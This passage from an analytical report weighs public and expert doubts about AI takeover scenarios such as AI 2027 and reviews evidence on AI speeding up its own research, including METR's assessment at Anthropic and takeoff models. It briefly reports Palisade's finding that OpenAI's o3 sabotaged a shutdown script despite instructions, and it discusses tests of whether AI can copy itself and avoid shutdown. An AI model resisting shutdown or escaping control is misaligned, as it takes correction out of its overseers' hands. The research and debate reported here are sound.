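| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

The statement's wording probably encouraged the most common answer. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so many people compared the three and decided AI was the least serious. Others brought up climate change. Someone can rank AI below all of these and still want governments to address it. The second reason mostly restates the disagreement, though several people who gave it were worried about other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens.

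The answer "not yet" bears most directly on takeoff scenarios. One person could not get Siri to take down text messages reliably. Another had written a research paper about the dangers of AI in 1984 and had still not seen them 39 years later. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people concluded from AI's present limits that nobody needs to worry now. That conclusion also assumes that AI will not improve quickly and that people will have time to react if it does. Both assumptions would be false in a fast takeoff.

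Some answers combined this with the point about priorities, for example by calling climate change a closer problem. The two reasons appeared together in 7.9% of explanations, more than any other pair. But two unrelated reasons this common would appear together in 7.8% by chance, so the overlap is not evidence that people generally connect them.

Those who trusted in human control mostly said that AI does only what people program it to do, or that someone could switch it off. This is partly a misunderstanding, since companies train modern AI on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

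The results come from a few hundred short comments, and the statement was about extinction, not the speed of AI progress. A person could reject it and still expect AI to automate all research by 2030. These reasons also come from a minority, since 59% of Americans in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

### What the public says now

The largest newer collection of open-ended answers dates from December 2025, when Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask users of its model Claude in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes hope and alarm as feelings in tension within each person more than as positions that divide people into camps. The most common concern was that AI is unreliable, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic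 Study*. That fits the "not yet" answers of 2023, because someone who often catches a chatbot making things up has reason to doubt that it could run a laboratory. But Claude's users don't represent the public, and Anthropic did not ask them why they doubted a catastrophe.

Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, including people who never use AI, and had them choose their worries from a list. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), adds that 56% feared becoming unable to think without AI and 52% feared a flood of misleading information. It also reports that far more people worried about criminals, terrorists or governments misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

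Yet Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the public's growing apprehension comes partly from a fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. The two findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible if people mean different things by control. A person can feel that nobody is directing the technology's development without imagining a machine that seizes power.

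So the public can doubt a takeover and still worry about AI. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and concern is rising among young adults (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults, overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, and respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of the people building it fear it could destroy humanity. Someone who sees AI as a better search engine that threatens their job has plenty of reason to dislike it, but little reason to find AI 2027 realistic.

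Some critics not only rank extinction below other problems but also argue that talking about it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, and every group remained much more concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence that ordinary people can hold both worries at once, but the experiments didn't test whether a parliament with little time for AI legislation can attend to both.

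### The public and the staff of an AI company

In August 2026 researchers asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. Both groups said when they expected AI to be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, whether or not anyone would use it for them. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to the hardest, making a Nobel-level discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030.

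Anthropic staff and US workers had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the two expectations were linked about as strongly in one group as in the other. An Anthropic engineer and a bookkeeper in Ohio who both expected AI to do half their work would therefore tend to give similar answers about unemployment. But the groups differed widely in how much of their own work they expected AI to be able to do. More than half the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of what they do now, while only 5% of US workers thought the same of their own jobs.

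Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, not about how the labour market works. If so, an economist who wanted to persuade the public that mass unemployment was coming would only need to convince them that AI will be able to do their jobs. But the evidence is a correlation between answers to two questions, and people who are gloomy about AI might choose high numbers for both without reasoning from one to the other.

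The groups also differ on how much time AI already saves. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that when Sacher and colleagues fed people's answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's 17.1%. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. Even the lower figure is more than twice the usual growth rate of the US economy, so by historical standards the public expects a lot from AI.

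*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe has seen nothing like this. But human attention now holds the agents back, since even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. The company with the best evidence of a speedup therefore also provides some support for the argument, made by sceptics such as Narayanan, that people remain the bottleneck.

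The staff's expectations are hard to weigh. Staff see new systems before anyone else, but they also chose to work at an AI company, many presumably because they already expected powerful AI, and some will get rich if they are right. The survey method also widens the gap a little. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of US adults answered "don't know". Sacher and colleagues left those answers out, while staff had no such option. If a fifth of adults had no opinion about Nobel-level discoveries, the 39% who expected one would be about 31% of all those questioned. When the polling company repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

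### What experts disagree about

Experts do not all share the expectations of Anthropic's staff. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Only 27% of respondents thought that existing methods could produce it, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have held both of the last two views, perhaps because they had in mind catastrophes that do not require AGI.

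Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37% of all respondents agreed), that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly (35%), and that talk of catastrophe is overstated (43%). Others see future AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, which 51% of all respondents expected.

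Experts who knew little about AI safety research were more likely to hold the first view. Only 21% of all the experts surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

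Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. This may be true, but the data support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The 15% who trusted the off switch despite knowing about scalable oversight were roughly four people. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a safety fellowship. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

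Field also ran a small experiment that counts against this explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts. The texts included an extract from Aschenbrenner's essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the safety argument, and a news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, Russell's summary should have made some difference, although people can't learn much from five minutes of reading.

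The objections experts wrote in their own words are more revealing. One complained that Aschenbrenner extrapolates from a graph, and that the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows if applied to computer chips. Another said that language models have broad knowledge but lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. Evidence can count for or against both objections, because they are claims about rates and mechanisms.

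In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such claims on a larger scale. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI risk between April 2018 and March 2026. For each argument, the models listed the conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identified where the two conflicted. The table shows the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

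| What the guests disagree about | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. On existential risk, claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. So these speakers sometimes dispute the facts, but much less than one would expect from how often they rely on them.

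Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger is overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he expects many well-behaved AIs to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Buterin disagrees with AI 2027 on much the same question, whether defenders' AI would keep pace with the attacker's.

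Koçak and colleagues found thousands of conflicting pairs on existential risk, but these come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. One host chose all the guests, and not all of them are AI experts. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. This supports the extraction step but is weaker evidence that the models classified the disagreements correctly.

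A very different study, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, came to a similar conclusion. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and it had 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either number. Koçak and colleagues note that this disagreement, too, came from forecasts and causal models, although participants had every opportunity to bring up differences in values.

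The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. The groups were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Part of the difference from the 2100 forecasts comes from counting more kinds of harm, but the longer forecasts also suggest that many sceptics doubt the speed of the scenarios more than their outcomes.

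### Where lay and expert doubts overlap

Members of the public tend to base their doubts on what AI does for them today, the other problems they care about and a belief that people will stay in charge. Experts more often argue about how fast AI can improve, what would hold it back and how it could cause harm. Kaveh, Luuk, Narayanan and Kapoor all make this kind of argument in their objections about factories, experiments and adoption.

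But many experts also say "not yet". In Field's survey 42% did, and ten podcast guests argued that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence, which Koçak and colleagues found to be one of the main optimistic arguments. The 42% is not comparable with the 21.6% in the 2023 coding, because Field's respondents rated a ready-made statement while the public had to think of the reason themselves. One of Field's respondents considered "evil corporations" a more pressing risk than evil AI, and another worried more about slow damage to society from fake news and inequality. About a third of Field's sample believed in an off switch, although that belief sounds like a beginner's mistake.

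Two members of the public in the 2023 coding asked how an AI without a body could hurt anyone, and Kaveh has written at length about a version of that question.

Public and expert doubts differ mostly in the reasons people give for the same conclusion. "Siri can't take dictation" and "neural networks can't synthesise new knowledge" both lead to "not yet". The first is about one product on one day, while the second is a prediction that a whole family of systems will keep failing at something, so it can turn out to be wrong. An expert's doubt doesn't deserve more trust simply because an expert holds it. A specific mechanism can make a doubt sound better founded than it is, just as specific details can make a scenario sound more likely.

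### Which doubts events have weakened

Doubts based on what AI could do in 2023 have held up worst. One person told Rethink Priorities that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", which was a fair description of how most people used chatbots then. By the summer of 2026, the best models were often completing software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. Superintelligence had still not been built and no AI had taken over, but anyone who says "not yet" now needs a reason other than what AI could do in 2023.

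The experts' complaint about naive extrapolation has also weakened. Todd found that most forecasters expected too little progress, so people who simply extended the trends would have done better than most. The experts are still right that every exponential trend in a finite world ends, but that doesn't tell us when, and sceptics who expected the end by now were wrong. The belief that existing methods cannot produce AGI is also harder to defend given METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, though speeding up research is not the same as doing it alone.

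In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, and the researchers could still have shut the model down by other means. The result refutes the view that AI only does what people tell it to do, but not the view that people can stop an AI that disobeys. The argument that AI is harmless because it has no feelings could be answered without new evidence, since a chess engine has no feelings and still beats its opponents.

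Someone may reasonably care more about the climate than about AI, whatever AI can do. But events can weaken the factual part of that ranking, the belief that AI is the more distant problem. That belief was common in 2023 and is harder to defend when the people building AI expect it to do most of their own jobs within four years.

The doubts about bottlenecks have held up best. Anthropic's employees cannot read everything their agents produce, and most organisations have changed far less than Anthropic. Kaveh's objection that an AI would need mines, factories and transport has hardly been tested, because no AI has tried to build an industry. The surviving doubts are mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which is also what supporters of the scenarios have the least data on.

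### Reasons and rationalisations

The surveys and the podcast analysis record what people say, which may not be what convinced them. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the knit or the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned its position. Someone may likewise dismiss an AI takeover because it feels absurd, then cite climate change or computing power when asked for a reason. Koçak and colleagues claim to know only what speakers said, not their private reasoning.

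Believers can rationalise just as easily. An Anthropic employee may cite the trend in time horizons when they were really persuaded by a year of lunches with colleagues who all expect superintelligence. Experts' rationalisations may be harder to spot, because experts have more facts to choose from.

One test is whether people change their minds when the reason they gave no longer holds. Someone who said in 2023 that AI was no threat because it couldn't write a working program should be more worried by now, unless their doubt rested on another reason. The adversarial collaboration tried to avoid this problem by having people name in advance the evidence that would change their forecasts. They expected that evidence to have a small effect, one point in twenty. This could mean that their stated cruxes were not what divided them, or that they would learn little about 2100 from anything likely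 to happen before 2030. To find out which, someone would have to return to the same 22 people as the answers come in and see whether their forecasts move as much as they said they would.

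## Whether AI can speed up its own development

A reader could doubt the spies, robots and biological weapons in AI 2027 and still expect superintelligence within a few years, provided AI can do enough AI research to speed up the development of its successors. There is more evidence about this step than about the others, because AI companies already use AI in their research and outsiders have begun to measure the effect.

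### The milestones in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast has four milestones, each with a progress multiplier:

| Milestone | Date in AI 2027 | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: codes as well as the best engineers, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): can replace the best human researchers | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better at AI research than any person | November 2027 | 250 |
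| Superintelligence: far better than any person at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

These multipliers, like the story's multiplier of 4 for March, apply only to progress in algorithms. With a multiplier of 250, one day brings about eight months of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the last step would take humans alone 95 years, but it takes about two months if the multiplier climbs smoothly from 250 to 2,000 along the way. Nobody has measured a multiplier anywhere near 25, so the later figures are guesses about research done by systems that do not exist.

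### From faster researchers to faster progress

Labour uplift is how much more work a researcher gets done with AI, and it can be much larger than the progress multiplier. Suppose a 100-day project is half coding, which AI makes ten times faster, and half waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, which AI doesn't speed up. The project now takes 55 days, so it runs about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so faster coding can at most double its speed.

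By the same arithmetic, at most 4% of the work can stay at the old pace if the multiplier is to reach 25, and at most 0.4% if it is to reach 250. The later milestones therefore depend on AI removing almost every bottleneck.

This sum assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever has become faster. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies if researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and other work were only useful in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled, since researchers would still have had to do the other work. So extra code must be useful even without a matching increase in other work. In a standard economic model in which research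 output is the square root of code times the square root of everything else, eight times the code gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The uplift depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If extra code is of limited use, researchers will spend less time coding, and AI must have made them at least 20 times faster at it to explain the eightfold rise. If code can easily replace other work, they will code nearly all day, and a speedup of about four times is enough. The uplift is between about 2.7 and 3.1 in both cases.

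Progress also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, the uplift of 2.8 from eight times as much code makes research only 1.77 times faster. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Even 1.77 may be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, so some of Anthropic's extra code may be padding. Some may be useful but trivial, such as a dashboard nobody would have bothered to build by hand. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools, not counting any help AI gives with the rest of the job, and acknowledges that others at METR disagree.

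### When each improvement speeds up the next

An intelligence explosion requires more than a one-time speedup, however large, because the gains from each round of research must also outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Economists express this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency means how much research an AI does per unit of computing power. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles.

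If *r* = 1.2, efficiency doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 89% as long (1.78/2). If *r* = 0.8, each doubling needs 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.38, times as much work as the one before, so it takes 19% longer even with twice as many researchers.

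Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the tenth doubling | 28 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Time for all ten | 12.3 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

A small difference in *r* can therefore determine whether a takeoff speeds up or fades. With *r* = 1.2, the formula makes efficiency infinite after about four and a half years, as the AI 2027 timelines model did with the time horizon, though nobody expects this to happen literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such a curve requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. If building and testing a new model always takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve generations a year, however much better each one is. Growth could still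 be faster than exponential, but it would reach a speed limit before becoming infinite. Ord also notes that these models describe growth in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has a good model of growth in intelligence itself.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, which is the logarithm of annual growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) divided by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff at leading companies (about 2.4-fold). The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

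The simpler models assume that enough mediocre researchers can match one outstanding researcher, so some number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI must also keep taking over tasks it previously could not do, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. The paper estimates the pace of automation from METR's time horizon and from how long research tasks take people. Its central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. That looks fast enough to meet the condition, and efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

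Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of draws. That figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments use.

### Whether experiments hold everything back

That exclusion matters because many sceptics expect the loop to break there. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 46%. Even with *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take 22% longer than the one before. The loop would accelerate only if *r* were above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Of the central estimates above, only the one for language models is higher, and barely. (The comparison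 is rough, because the studies measure research effort in different ways.)

The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If researchers can train a small test model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many tests on the same chips. If the computing power needed for every experiment fell as fast as that needed for AI labour, the threshold would fall back to 1. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and a company can only find this out with training runs close to the size of its best model. It tends to make those runs larger every year, so efficiency gains don't allow it to do more of them.

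Estimates also differ on how much labour can make up for scarce chips. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same chips makes research 3.5 times faster, and adding more labour can raise the speedup without limit. If labour and experiments complement each other as tightly as the two halves of the 100-day project, ten times the labour makes research only 1.8 times faster, and no amount of labour can more than double its speed. Tadepalli cites estimates by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that range from fixed proportions, in which extra labour alone is useless, to easy substitution. Inference Magazine's estimate for automated coding, at most a threefold speedup, falls within this range. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of a fivefold speedup for the same milestone requires researchers to get considerably more out of each experiment.

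Even if computing power is scarce, progress may not be slow, because companies keep buying chips. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which in Greenblatt's formula raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year even without any contribution from AI. But if chips are the bottleneck, a shortage of factories, power stations or investors could slow the takeoff, and so could government restrictions on chips.

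### METR's trials with programmers

In the most careful early measurement, AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

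METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February 2026 update, METR reported that tasks with AI now took the original developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks these figures understate the speedup, because the developers who gain most from AI no longer want to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the developers who gain most from AI.

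The 19% figure, which sceptics still quote, describes tools that developers have since replaced, and METR itself no longer trusts the study's design to measure current ones. The more lasting result is the gap between how fast developers felt they were working and their measured speed, which casts doubt on every estimate that relies on asking people.

Such estimates are common because they are easy to collect. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times faster. Their median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The difference makes sense if people use AI for many things that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people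 who claimed gains of ten times or more, and found that the two whose public work it could check had both overstated their gains.

Companies have used weaker surveys to judge their own progress. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made in its February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and the framing of its questions.

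### What researchers expected

In August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, from coding assistants to systems that carry out whole research projects. One scientist at a leading company thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research.

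The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. The interviews can't show which group was right. Of the 182 people invited, 157 declined or did not reply, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

The interviews are more useful for what they suggest about secrecy. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the models best at research for themselves. Twelve mentioned the advantage this would give over competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers can't also do research. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that companies have to show investors growing revenue, so they can't hold a model back. If the majority is right, a company's progress could speed up while outsiders still see its older models,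 and only someone with access to the company could tell.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got such access in 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

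The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out:

| Analysis | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
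| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure with other developers' models. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

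*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions cover most of the key evidence and extend to the analysis of bottlenecks. The company said the redacted material could help other developers.

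If the result is right, Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra works backwards from the headline figure. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training computing power, so if only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be about 2 to 3 times as fast as before. This is the number to compare with AI 2027's multipliers. If experiments and labour matter about equally, the labour uplift must be the square of that speedup, between 4 and 9. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

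That is much higher than the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from the company's code a few months earlier. Newer models may have raised the uplift that quickly, and AI may now help with much more than coding. Something besides AI labour may also have sped up the research. The staff reports can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the developers in METR's trial judged their own speed so badly.

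### How sceptics read the report

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests computing power for experiments as a candidate. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more of it, and METR's point about training does not rule this out. Allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In a rough calculation where labour and experiment computing both rise 2.5-fold, research becomes 2.5 times faster under Greenblatt's formula, and labour accounts for 55% of the change. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves AI responsible for about 44%. Research would still speed up by the same amount, but with a labour uplift of 2.5 instead of more than 5. The acceleration could continue only as long as the company kept adding chips, which is why Tadepalli thinks the result favours regulating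 the computing power used for research.

Another sceptical reading is that progress jumped once and then returned to its usual rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this defensible if only Anthropic's public models are counted, with the jump at Mythos, a model from spring 2026. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, the unreleased models cover only a few months, so they are better evidence that the faster pace has lasted than that it is still increasing.

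Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up when companies began training models to reason step by step, and that these models improved two to three times as fast as others. A new training method can therefore produce a speedup of this size without AI doing the research. This is a weaker explanation for the 2026 speedup, because reasoning models were already common for much of METR's comparison period.

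Others doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. A computer can check most benchmark answers, and companies train models heavily on tasks of that kind. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update to its time-horizon work that included tasks requiring judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the results did not surprise Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

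This result fits the 100-day project well. If choosing what to investigate is a tenth of AI research and AI can't help with it, the multiplier can't go above 10, far less than a superhuman AI researcher would provide. But it could still rise to several times its current level. Models' judgement may also improve, and next year's models may be able to design evaluations that today's can't.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the circumstances. The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's stock-market launch, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and the company had removed the best evidence. Salvaggio calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic", but METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR was also willing to contradict the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated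 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the size of the result surprised at least one of the people best placed to predict it. These points don't replace the missing evidence, but they make it unlikely that the report was a publicity exercise.

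A doubling of speed is also compatible with a takeoff that fades. METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving while the company was also hiring people and adding chips, but it did not measure *r*. If *r* is 0.8, AI could double the pace of research this year and progress could still slow once AI had to sustain it alone. So the report is strong evidence that the early part of AI 2027's chain can happen, but it provides much less evidence about the multipliers of 25 and above.

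### What would settle it

More data will help settle the disagreement over automated AI research only if the two sides expect different things from it. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop for experts with very different expectations about such research. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), concludes that they start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side may find that new evidence fits its own view. For example, if the share of code written by AI rises from 80% to 99%, someone who thinks coding limits research will see the start of a takeoff. Someone who thinks experiments or judgement limit it will have expected the same rise, and will expect little to follow.

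Measurements closer to the disputed steps would be more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing power among uses, and how much of their research budget goes on capital instead of people. It stresses that no single measure is enough. A company that spends more on chips and less on staff might be replacing its researchers with AI, or it might be short of computing power for experiments. Tracking how it divides its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments would help distinguish these explanations.

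A company could also test the bottleneck directly. It could give some research teams twice as much AI labour and others twice as much computing power for experiments, then compare how much their methods improve over six months. If the teams with more AI labour gained almost nothing, a software-only explosion would look unlikely. This design would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.

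It will be easier to tell whether the jump was a one-off. METR could repeat its assessment in 2027 with the same index. After a single jump, the pace of progress should stay about the same or fall back, while a self-reinforcing loop should increase it again. That increase would be evidence for a loop in software alone only if it were larger than the extra chips and staff can explain.

The rate at which software efficiency improves would be the most useful number to know. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth, but existing estimates of the rate differ about tenfold. Each AI company could measure it by recording how much computing power its newest methods need to match an older model's scores. Publishing the figure would show competitors how good those methods are, so outsiders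 will probably depend on assessors like METR for it.

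## Whether AI favours attackers in computer security

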